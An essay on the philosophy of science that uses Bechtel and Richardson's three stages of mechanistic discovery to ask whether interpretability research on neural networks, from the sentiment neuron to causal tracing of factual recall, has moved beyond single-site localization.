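# Has mechanistic interpretability moved from direct localization to integrated systems?

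## Bechtel and Richardson's three stages and how to test a field against them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding parts inside it and working out what each part contributes. A network learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody decides beforehand what each part should do. Researchers have to find that out after training, much as physiologists have to work out what the parts of an organ do. Over the years they have proposed very different kinds of parts: single neurons, small groups of connected neurons, patterns spread across many neurons, and features that a second network has learned to pick out.

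Biologists have dealt with this kind of problem for longer, and the philosophers of science William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied it in *Discovering Complexity* (1993, republished 2010), using cases from cell biology, cognitive neuroscience and genetics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* counts the book as the earliest clear statement of the "new mechanism", a movement that holds that explaining a phenomenon in these sciences means showing how parts and their organization produce it. Bechtel and Richardson described a common path in which researchers first assign a whole capacity to one part, then divide it among several parts, and later find that the parts depend on one another.

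It is hard to judge whether interpretability has gone through the same stages, because researchers have changed their view of what the parts are. Such a change can be progress through the stages or a return to the first one with better candidates for the parts.

### Decomposition, localization and near-decomposability

Decomposition means dividing a system into parts, or its activity into component tasks. Localization means assigning a task to the part that carries it out. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, distinguishes working from the top down, by analysing a capacity into subtasks, from working from the bottom up, by taking the system apart into components. A localization connects the two and is always a hypothesis that a particular component carries out a particular operation. It can therefore go wrong if either the list of tasks or the list of components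 is bad.

Both procedures are heuristics, shortcuts for people who cannot check every possibility. Following Bechtel and Richardson, Ylikoski describes a heuristic as efficient, fallible and systematically biased. It is fast because it assumes something about the domain, and it gives wrong answers wherever that assumption is false. Both procedures assume near-decomposability, a condition formulated by the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon. A system is nearly decomposable when interactions within its subsystems matter more to what the parts do than interactions between subsystems.

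Simon illustrated the idea with heat in a building. The air in each room settles to an even temperature quickly, while heat leaks through the walls slowly. One can therefore study a room on its own over a few minutes, but over a day one has to account for the neighbouring rooms, though only for their average temperatures. The same condition can be shown in a square table of how strongly each part influences every other part, with the parts of one subsystem next to each other. In a nearly decomposable system, the large numbers lie in blocks along the diagonal, and the numbers outside the blocks are small but not zero. If large numbers are spread across the whole table, studying one part at a time reveals little about the whole system, and Ylikoski considers it an open question whether beings as limited as humans could understand it.

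Localization requires less than its critics sometimes suppose. On Ylikoski's account, a part may be scattered over several places and serve several processes, and the processing need not run in a straight line. Localization does presuppose that researchers can study the components separately and understand what each does on its own. These allowances matter for neural networks, where a part spread across a thousand neurons is inconvenient but does not refute localization.

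### The three stages

Bechtel's *Dynamics and Decomposition* (1997) summarizes the path, using the study of language in the brain as its example. Scientists often begin by attributing an overall activity of the system to a single component, which Bechtel and Richardson call direct or simple localization. Paul Broca did this in 1861 when he attributed articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex. Such a claim explains little even when it is true. Ylikoski points out that it identifies what produces the effect but not how, so the same question then has to be answered about the component. The advantage of such a claim is that new evidence can quickly show where it falls short.

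In the second stage, complex localization, researchers divide the capacity into subtasks and assign each to a different part. Many of Broca's readers thought he had localized language in general, but in 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished various language-related tasks and placed them in different areas. Bechtel adds that complex localizations assume a linear system in which each part does its work and passes the result forward.

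Researchers then often find that later parts also act on earlier ones. Bechtel and Richardson call this an integrated system. Its parts still do different things, but they depend on one another, typically through feedback, so much of the explanation lies in how they are organized. For language, Bechtel cites Terrence Deacon's 1997 work, which drew on experiments in which electrically stimulating different areas of cortex disturbed speech in different ways. Deacon proposed that areas with the same effect form loops that settle into a stable state before passing anything on. A larger example is the map of the macaque visual system that Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen published in 1991, with 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all possible ones. Most of these connections run both ways, but neuroscientists still assign colour, shape and movement to different regions.

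An integrated system still has parts. Bechtel was writing against cognitive scientists who thought that heavy interaction rules out decomposition. He argued that the parts keep a "first-order independence", meaning that one can say what activity each part carries out even though others modulate it. He later put more weight on cycles in *Mechanism and Biological Explanation* (2011), arguing that operations in sequence cannot explain how an organism maintains itself. Silberstein and Chemero, however, hold in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that some explanations in systems neuroscience violate both the decomposition and localization heuristics.

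### Fermentation: one enzyme, a chain, a cycle

One chapter of the book follows research on fermentation through all three stages. Its section headings, which AbeBooks lists, go from direct localization in an enzyme named zymase to a "complex linear model" and then to an integrated system.

Yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide, and for much of the nineteenth century biologists such as Louis Pasteur held that only living cells could do it. In 1897, Buchner's *Alcoholic Fermentation Without Yeast Cells* reported that juice pressed from yeast could also ferment sugar. Buchner ground a kilogram of brewer's yeast with quartz sand and a fine mineral powder, then squeezed the paste at 400 to 500 atmospheres to obtain about half a litre of clear juice. When he mixed the juice with a strong solution of cane sugar, it began giving off carbon dioxide within an hour and continued for days.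 Neither chloroform nor a filter fine enough to hold back every yeast cell stopped the fermentation. Buchner concluded that fermentation does not need anything as complicated as a cell, and that a dissolved substance, "undoubtedly a protein", causes it. He named the substance zymase.

Here the whole capacity belongs to one part, but the evidence for that part was thin. Buchner had not isolated zymase, and when he precipitated the juice with alcohol and stirred the solid into water, the filtered liquid no longer fermented anything. In effect, "zymase" was a name for whatever in the juice caused fermentation. He also left open whether zymase belonged with the known enzymes, since those only split molecules by adding water, and turning sugar into alcohol is a much more drastic rearrangement.

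Bechtel recounts in *Building Interlevel Theories* that the juice's rate of fermentation dropped steeply after a few minutes. While trying to explain this, Arthur Harden and William Young found in 1906 that zymase works only in the presence of a second substance, a coenzyme, which withstands heat and passes through a membrane. Clowes concluded from this in *A critical study of the conditions under which zymase ...* that zymase consisted of two parts. Harden and Young also found that adding phosphate made the juice ferment faster for a while, and that the extra carbon dioxide was proportional to the phosphate.

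Other chemists looked for the intermediate substances between sugar and alcohol. Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb offered the most widely accepted scheme in 1914. In it, sugar splits into two molecules of methylglyoxal, a three-carbon compound. Methylglyoxal gives rise to pyruvic acid, which loses carbon dioxide to become acetaldehyde, and acetaldehyde becomes alcohol. The scheme divided fermentation into a series of smaller reactions, each a separate task. Bechtel notes that even this model contained a kind of cycle, because acetaldehyde takes part in the reaction that makes more pyruvic acid. Neuberg and Kerb had included the cycle to make the reactions balance. The difference between a linear chain and an integrated system is evidently one of degree, and the same will be true of neural networks.

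The proposed chain lasted about twenty years, partly because of how researchers tested candidate intermediates. Their maxim was that nothing could be an intermediate in fermentation unless it fermented as fast as sugar itself. The compound that took up Harden and Young's phosphate fermented slowly, so the two excluded it as a by-product. It was in fact part of the pathway, and it fermented slowly because making the extract had destroyed enzymes it needed. Methylglyoxal failed the same test outright, since living cells would not ferment it at all, but the experimenters blamed the procedure and kept the compound, which was not part of the pathway. The maxim makes good sense for a simple chain but, as Bechtel observes, could mislead researchers when the system was more complex. Because they had designed the test for a simple chain, the second stage, they missed evidence for the third.

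What broke the chain open was adenosine triphosphate, or ATP, which chemists isolated in 1929 and which releases a large amount of heat when it gives up phosphate. In 1932 Otto Meyerhof and Karl Lohmann proposed that phosphate groups link the energy-releasing steps to the energy-consuming ones. A year later Gustav Embden and his colleagues published a pathway whose intermediates carry phosphate. By the end of the decade biochemists had a coherent picture of it:

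1. Early steps attach phosphate to the sugar, partly at the expense of ATP.
2. The sugar splits into two fragments. These lose hydrogen to a carrier molecule, NAD+, which thereby becomes NADH.
3. Later steps transfer phosphate from the fragments and rebuild ATP.
4. A final step takes the hydrogen back off NADH and so restores NAD+.

The first step uses a product of the third, and the second uses NAD+, which only the fourth can replace. According to teaching slides from the University of Richmond (2021), an organism that breaks down glucose this way must therefore regenerate NAD+ or its metabolism will stop.

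Each enzyme in this picture still has its own reaction, which a chemist can describe without mentioning the others. But a complete list of the reactions would not explain why fermentation continues, or why Harden and Young's juice slowed down when phosphate ran short. To explain these, we need to know how the reactions are organized. Bechtel still insists that the three decades spent taking the process apart were not wasted, because Embden and Meyerhof built their models from the results.

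The phenomenon changed as well. According to the lecture slides of UC San Diego's *Mechanistic Ideas of Life*, the discovery of ATP changed the understood purpose of fermentation from making alcohol to extracting energy from sugar and storing it, with alcohol as a by-product.

### What a failed localization tells a researcher

A field need not pass through all three stages. It may stop at the second because the system really is a chain, or skip the first because someone starts with a good list of subtasks. In *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, the book's opening chapter, Bechtel and Richardson present decomposition and localization as one strategy among many, suited to problems where nobody can yet say what a correct solution would look like. They call their own model an idealization, and Bechtel repeatedly qualifies his 1997 summary with "often" and "frequently".

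The opening chapter also warns against picking historical cases because they fit a favoured theme, since the history then only confirms what the writer already believed. Anyone who applies the scheme to a new field runs the same risk. Bechtel and Richardson hoped to avoid it by starting from a strategy that they had independent grounds for, though they conceded that it lacked the experimental support that other psychological heuristics have. They proposed using the three stages as a kind of null hypothesis, a set of expectations that makes it easier to see what else influenced a science. A departure from the stages is then as useful a finding as a match.

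The same chapter includes the remark that "failures of localization can be as revealing as successes", and Ylikoski explains how. When a localization fails, the researcher has either decomposed the system wrongly or not decomposed it far enough. Both happened in fermentation research, where methylglyoxal was the wrong substance and zymase was too coarse, a single name for many things. It helps to begin with a crude hypothesis because it can fail in only a few ways, which makes the mistake easier to find. An elaborate hypothesis can fail in so many ways that the researcher learns little from the failure.

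A localization can fail because it assumes the wrong tasks, just as it can fail because it picks the wrong components. Bechtel's example is the governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine, a spindle with hinged arms that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and, through a linkage, close the steam valve. The arms turn the engine's speed into an angle that the linkage can use. An engineer programming a speed regulator would list quite different operations, none of which corresponds to what the arms do. Although the governor's parts have distinct jobs, someone working from the programmer's list would not find a part for each item. A researcher who studies a language model using a list of subtasks from a grammar book or a logic textbook runs the same risk.

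If localization keeps failing, researchers may have to reconsider what they were trying to explain. *Discovering Complexity* (1993) has a chapter on this, "Reconstituting the Phenomena". Ylikoski takes his example from Robert Cummins and colleagues, who suggested in 2004 that "the visual system" may be a collection of fairly independent systems, most of which guide quick actions and contribute nothing to the three-dimensional scene that a person consciously sees. If so, someone looking for the part of "the visual system" that performs some function has drawn the system's boundaries in the wrong place. The last resort is to give up on parts altogether. Ylikoski advises against this for the brain, on the grounds that the extreme version is false and that nobody knows how to study a system without parts.

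The scheme therefore allows researchers to choose new parts. Between 1897 and 1939, the parts of fermentation changed from one supposed protein to a protein with a coenzyme, then to a series of compounds and reactions, and then to a different series with phosphate attached. These changes all occurred within a single progression through the three stages. When interpretability researchers replace one kind of part with another, that alone does not show that they have departed from the stages.

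### The parts of a neural network

The book treats networks as a hard case. Its ninth chapter has a section on parallel distributed processing, the neural-network research of the 1980s, and ends with one headed "Mechanistic Explanations without Functional Decomposition and Localization". By 1997 Bechtel could point to evidence that functions can be localized in some networks. In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto had trained a system of three small networks and a gate that chose among them. The task was to report either which letter the system had received or where the letter was. During training one network took over the "where" task and another the "what" task, although nobody had assigned them. Most of the networks that interpretability researchers study aren't built from separate networks in this way, and several kinds of things could count as their parts.

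A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The output, called the neuron's activation, is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and f is the function. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with each input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the outputs of earlier layers.

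The activations of a layer with n neurons can be treated as a point in an n-dimensional activation space, with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of numbers, one for each neuron. To measure how strongly the pattern is present, one multiplies each activation by the matching number and adds the results. If two neurons have activations 3 and 4, the reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the reading along (0.8, −0.6) is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. The same activity is spread across both neurons but lies entirely along one of these two directions. A single neuron is the special case of a direction that lies along an axis, so a researcher who has given up on neurons as parts can still try other directions.

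Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Each layer has ordinary neurons as well as attention heads, which move information between positions. A head compares the current position with earlier ones, assigns each a share of its attention, with the shares summing to one, and adds a blend of their information to the current position's stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

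Because all components write to one shared stream, a component in a late layer can read the output of any component before it. The architecture therefore doesn't confine strong interactions to separate groups of components, and if a transformer is nearly decomposable, training has made it so. Within the processing of one token, signals run only from earlier layers to later ones. This leaves open whether a transformer's parts can form an integrated system without the feedback that biologists usually find in such systems.

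Researchers often study what a part does by ablation, which means removing or replacing its activity and seeing what changes in the output. They may set the activity to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. Neuropsychologists draw similar conclusions from brain damage, but Bechtel cautions that a double dissociation does not prove that two fully separate pathways exist. In a double dissociation, one injury impairs task A and spares task B, while another injury does the reverse. David Plaut and colleagues produced this pattern in 1996 by damaging a single network. Bechtel adds that such networks can behave this way because their parts do different work. An ablation can thus be good evidence that a part contributes something particular but poor evidence that it works alone. Harden and Young made a related mistake with their extract when they took damage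 from their own preparation to be a fact about the pathway.

### Two readings and five questions

On the retracing reading, interpretability has moved through Bechtel and Richardson's three stages in order. If so, later explanations should give the parts smaller tasks than earlier ones did. Researchers should first describe the parts as working in sequence and then find that they depend on one another, and explanations should rest increasingly on how the parts fit together. Parts identified in earlier work should often remain as components of later accounts, as the enzymes did.

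On the restoration reading, researchers responded to each failure of localization by choosing new parts for which localization worked again. This predicts a cycle in which claims of the form "this part does that" run into problems, researchers switch to another kind of part, and they make equally simple claims about the new parts until those run into problems too. It also predicts that the older parts drop out of the explanation.

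Counting how often a field has changed the parts it proposes cannot settle which reading is right, because the scheme allows new parts. Asking the following questions about each case can help more.

1. What are the parts, and did researchers fix them before they assigned functions? A neuron exists in the design of the network whatever anyone believes about it. A direction that someone selected because it tracks a certain property is more like zymase, a part known by its function. In that situation a successful localization is partly the result of the selection, and it needs support from evidence that played no role in choosing the part.

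2. Do they assign a whole capacity to a part, or a subtask? This separates direct from complex localization. The answer depends on how one describes the capacity, so the description has to come from the researchers' own claim at the time.

3. Do the parts work in sequence, or do they depend on one another? A diagram with many arrows does not settle this. The Neuberg and Kerb scheme contained a loop and remained close to a chain. What matters is whether changing one part alters what the others do, beyond passing them a different input.

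4. Can one state a part's task in isolation? In an integrated system the answer is still partly yes, given Bechtel's first-order independence. If one can say nothing about a part without describing most of the system, the case has gone past the third stage and localization has failed.

5. What failed, and what did researchers change in response? They may have added parts of the same kind, switched to another kind, added connections, or redescribed the capacity. Only the second of these is what the restoration reading is about.

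If the retracing reading is correct, the answers to questions 2, 3 and 4 should shift in one direction over the years, whereas if the restoration reading is correct, those answers should keep returning to where they were while the answers to 1 and 5 keep changing. Both readings can be true of different things. A new kind of part might restore simple statements about what each part does, while the account of how the parts combine grows steadily more integrated. This is roughly what happened with fermentation, where new parts, the phosphate-carrying compounds, were introduced just as the explanation changed from a chain to a cycle. The two readings conflict outright only if research under each new choice of parts ends in simple localization. If localization fails repeatedly under every choice of parts, neither reading describes the field, and the assumption of near-decomposability is in doubt.

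## Single-site claims about sentiment and factual recall

Broca's claim about articulate speech has two close counterparts in research on language models. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI reported that one unit in a network held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. In 2022 another group reported that models recall facts in one kind of component in the middle layers, at one position in the text. Other researchers tested each claim within about two years, and research on the two topics then developed differently.

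### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, only to predict the next byte (roughly one character) of Amazon product reviews. The network had a single layer of 4,096 units, which held a running summary of the text and were updated after every byte. Training took about a month and used more than 82 million reviews, with no labels showing which were favourable.

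"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" (Radford et al., 2017) trained a simple classifier on the final values of a network's units after it had processed labelled reviews. Inspecting each unit's contribution revealed one that tracked sentiment closely. On IMDB film reviews, its values formed two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Radford et al. inferred from this small gap that the unit held nearly everything the network retained about sentiment, and their abstract describes it as "a single unit which performs sentiment analysis". Holding the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text produced positive or negative reviews respectively, though some of the negative ones contained positive sentences.

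Locating sentiment in a single unit is a very pure form of direct localization. The unit was part of the network's design, but Radford and colleagues picked it out of thousands because it tracked sentiment, so the claim needed a further test to support it.

The inference from the small gap is also weak. If one unit does nearly as well as all of them together, the others add little to it, but they may still hold the same information. One can find out by removing the unit and seeing how well the rest do. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, did this with the original network's weights. They trained classifiers on all the units, on all but the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone, using four collections of reviews. Their results, in per cent correct, were:

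| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All but the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered the classifier's accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on one of the four datasets accuracy rose slightly. The remaining units outperformed the neuron on all four. The neuron came closest to the full set of units on IMDB, where Radford and colleagues had made their comparison, and trailed it by about three points on the other three datasets. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained classifiers on 1,000 random samples of 100 units each, and most of these outperformed the sentiment neuron alone.

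They also found a problem with the task researchers had assigned. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Stanford collection, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units' final values fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, hardly better than guessing. On short texts, those values evidently depend heavily on the last few words. Radford and colleagues had described the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, which is narrower than a judgment of a whole review.

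### Indicating a property and being needed

Donnelly and Roegiest withheld the unit from the classifier but left the network intact. Their experiment shows that the information is available elsewhere, but it doesn't show how the network would have behaved without the unit.

A unit indicates a property if one can read the property off its value, but the network needs the unit only if it performs worse without it. A car's fuel gauge, for example, indicates how much fuel is left, but the car still runs if the gauge is broken. Steering the sentiment neuron by holding it at −1 changed the text, so something in the network responds to that neuron, but other units might have had the same effect under normal conditions. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) reports that pushing newer models' activations along directions associated with emotions shifted their sentiment predictions. It interprets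 this as evidence that the models are sensitive to those directions, not that they normally rely on them.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested need directly, by ablating units in running networks. They used image classifiers of three sizes, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a large photograph collection (ImageNet). For each unit they computed

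selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on ships and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error grew.

If networks relied mainly on their selective units, removing more selective units should do more damage. The correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where most of the negative relationship came from early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues listed the sentiment neuron among the selective units that researchers had highlighted without testing whether more selective units mattered more to the network.

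Their result does not automatically apply to that neuron. They measured selectivity for the classes that a network had to output, and said that selectivity for other features might behave differently. Averaging over all classes can also hide a unit's importance, since *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reported that some units matter a good deal for particular classes and very little for overall accuracy. And if two units do the same work, removing just one changes nothing, a problem that *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises for all studies that ablate one unit at a time. One way to avoid this problem is to discourage selectivity during training, as Leavitt and Morcos did in an experiment described in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). Their networks did not need class-selective units and sometimes performed better without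 them.

Later work still located sentiment in a single part of the model, but a different part from the one in the original claim. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that one direction in activation space captures most of the positive–negative distinction in a range of language models, and that intervening on this direction changes their output. It also identifies a small set of attention heads and neurons involved, so it explains more of the mechanism than the 2017 claim did. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that deleting a direction for pleasant versus unpleasant emotion makes sentiment harder to read from the activations of three models, while deleting random directions does not. However, its classifier was trained on the intact activations, so it would do worse after losing a direction it used even if the same information remained elsewhere. Donnelly and Roegiest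 had trained a new classifier after each removal, which exposed the redundancy in the older network.

The restoration reading fits the sentiment research fairly well, because later work made a very similar claim about a direction instead of a neuron.

### Causal tracing

Researchers had already published circuits for an image classifier when the claim about facts appeared in February 2022. A circuit is an explanation in which several connected parts carry out a task. Single-site claims thus continued after multi-part explanations were available, which makes it hard to date the stages for the whole field.

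Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model stores its facts. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its activations.
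2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's tokens. The model loses some information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corruption but put back the clean activations at one layer and one token position. Everything after that point is computed as usual.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the third run, the restored state carries information that the answer depends on. If P is the probability of the correct answer, the total effect of the noise is P(clean) − P(corrupted), and the indirect effect of a state is P(restored) − P(corrupted). Repeating the third run for every layer and position maps where restoring a state raises P.

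Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring states had large effects at two sites. One was in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which was expected because the model makes its prediction there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring a single state recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. A GPT model processes each token without using the text after it, so the states at this position can't reflect the later words that ask for a location.

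They then restored the outputs of particular components. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLPs (the blocks of ordinary neurons) recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. When the researchers froze the MLPs in their corrupted state, restoring the lowest layers stopped helping, so the benefit of those layers must have passed through later MLPs.

From this they proposed that a middle-layer MLP takes in a representation of the subject and outputs properties the model has memorized about it. These outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. The "single site" is therefore a range of layers, and attention has a supporting role. This is still direct localization, though a less pure case than the sentiment neuron,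 because it attributes recall entirely to one kind of component at one position.

A trace of activations cannot establish storage by itself. The state at layer 15 includes whatever earlier layers have written into the stream, so it may carry information that the model stores elsewhere. To test storage, Meng and colleagues edited the weights with a method they called ROME. It treats one weight matrix W in an MLP as a memory that turns a key k, the pattern for a subject, into a value v, the information that follows about it, so that Wk ≈ v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, one computes its key k\*, searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaces W with

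Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

Here C summarizes which keys usually occur, and Λ is proportional to the error v\* − Wk\*. The correction makes Ŵk\* equal v\* while changing other memories as little as possible.

In tests on 7,500 false facts, the edited model ranked the new answer above the true one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when the researchers rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it still ranked the right answer higher 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before editing. Edits at layer 18, close to the peak of the trace, carried over best to rephrased prompts. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they had found where and how the model stores facts.

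### Editing facts where the trace is weak

The agreement was between averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked it fact by fact. If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work best at the layers where its trace is strong.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) examined 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. ROME and a related editing method change layers 4 to 9 of this model, but for many facts causal tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME still achieved, on average, 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between the strength of a fact's trace and the success of its edit was −0.13, and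 at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the strength of the trace raised this to 94.8%.

Nearly every edit succeeded, so the trace had little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% presumably comes from the one layer where edits failed. The second comparison is therefore less dramatic than it looks. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored the edits on rephrased prompts and neighbouring subjects, and when they used other editing methods. They also changed the editing problem to resemble causal tracing, adding noise to the subject and making the true answer the target. Even then, the trace explained only about 3% more of the variation.

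In their view, causal tracing still shows where a running model carries factual information, but where to intervene to change that information is a separate question. They suggested that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to store it, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They admitted that this is puzzling, because reordering a transformer's layers usually damages it badly.

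The experiment does remove the support that editing had seemed to give the localization claim. If an edit works at almost any layer, its success at layer 18 is poor evidence that layer 18 held the fact. For the same reason, steering with the sentiment neuron was weak evidence that the neuron held sentiment.

Later evidence mostly agrees, with exceptions. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work confirmed the weak relationship in further models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing strength and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked beyond the layers that tracing had identified. Both correlations are across layers, as in Meng and colleagues' work,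 so even the high one doesn't show that tracing an individual fact predicts where to edit it.

### From one site to a sequence of steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) re-examined recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, citing the mismatch between tracing and editing. They asked how information reaches the end of the prompt, rather than where a fact is. Using about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they blocked attention between chosen positions over several adjacent layers. If an answer depends on information passing between two positions at those layers, blocking attention between them should lower the answer's probability. Gene knockouts and the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small inspired the method.

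With a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they found three steps:

1. Early MLPs enrich the representation at the subject's last token with many attributes of the subject. For "Iron Man", the words most strongly present in GPT-2 XL at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Cancelling the early MLPs' contributions cut the share of such related words by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.
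2. Information about the relation, here ownership, moves to the last token of the prompt. Blocking it lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%.
3. Attention heads in higher layers use the relation to pick the right attribute, "Apple", out of the enriched subject. Blocking attention to the subject at these layers lowered the probability by up to 60%.

The third step does more than copy the attribute. Just before it, the correct attribute ranked about thousandth on average among the words that could be read from the subject's representation, and the attention update moved it to first. In about 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one attention head already linked the subject to the attribute. Facts are therefore partly stored in attention, which Meng and colleagues had described as only moving information.

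This is complex localization as Bechtel describes it. Giving the heads an unenriched subject reduced successful extraction by up to half, so the third step depends on the first, but the dependence runs one way, as in a chain. The original site still has a role, but a smaller one. MLPs still supply information at the subject's last token, although Geva and colleagues attribute more of this to the early layers. Factual recall thus fits the retracing reading much better than sentiment does. The single-site paper and the three-step paper appeared only fourteen months apart.

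The sequence does not account for every prompt. In GPT-2 XL, attention produced the answer this way for 68.2% of the prompts and MLPs for 31.3%, with some overlap. The counts also depend on translating intermediate activations into words, which Geva and colleagues describe as an approximation, especially in early layers.

### Factual recall in 2025 and 2026

Later evidence supports the order of the steps. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found that, in four architectures, information about the relation at the final token began to control the model's output at an earlier layer than information about the particular answer. The study's eight families of prompts covered word forms and symbols as well as facts, so the order may not be specific to factual recall.

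Which components perform which subtasks is less stable. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models but found facts more concentrated in attention in Qwen models. Within one model, the traced layer can change with the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris to a different layer for each of three phrasings (16, 12 and 20). Further training can also move the traced layer. *Moir* (2026) found that instruction tuning shifted the peak in a Qwen3 model from layer 8 to layer 14. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced formulas and verbal descriptions of general rules in GPT-J to layers 2 to 4, and instances of the same rules to layers 13 to 15.

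Experiments on small, purpose-built models show that facts can be stored in an MLP or in a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it first represents its tokens. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), replacing a transformer's MLP with one that stored different facts made the model give the new answers more than 99% of the time. This required changes to the transformer, including removing the residual connections through which layers share a stream. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on random pairings of subjects and attributes. They found that the subjects' embeddings stored the facts, while the MLP selected the attribute that the prompt asked for. The MLP still selected correctly when they froze it and gave the model suitable embeddings for entirely new pairings.

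Researchers still use the single-site version four years after the original paper. *Moir* chooses which layers to edit by causal tracing, and *Look Before You Leap* (2026) cites the middle-layer MLP result as established and uses it as the basis for a method to reduce factual errors. Researchers also apply the single-site approach to new capacities. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a model's judgment of whether it can answer a question to a region about two-thirds of the way through the network, later than the region for the facts themselves.

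"Recalling a fact" may be the wrong capacity to localize. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) compared different tasks that require the same fact. During training, models often acquired a fact for one task without being able to use it in another, and the paper reports distinct sets of parameters behind the different tasks. If this holds generally, a search for the place where a model keeps a fact starts from a mistaken description of what the model does. Early research on fermentation made a similar mistake in searching for what makes alcohol.

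## Curve circuits in an image classifier

Before the single-site claim about facts, a group at OpenAI studied circuits in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained to sort ImageNet photographs into categories. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying the network's neurons and weights one by one, much as early microscopists studied cells. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that the basic units of a network are features, which correspond to directions in activation space; that weights connect these features into circuits; and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. In practice, most of the features they described were single neurons.

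InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in an image. Each "neuron" is a detector repeated across the image, with a separate activation at each position. Two neurons in neighbouring layers are therefore connected by a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, and researchers can look at the pattern these weights form.

### The evidence that ten neurons detect curves

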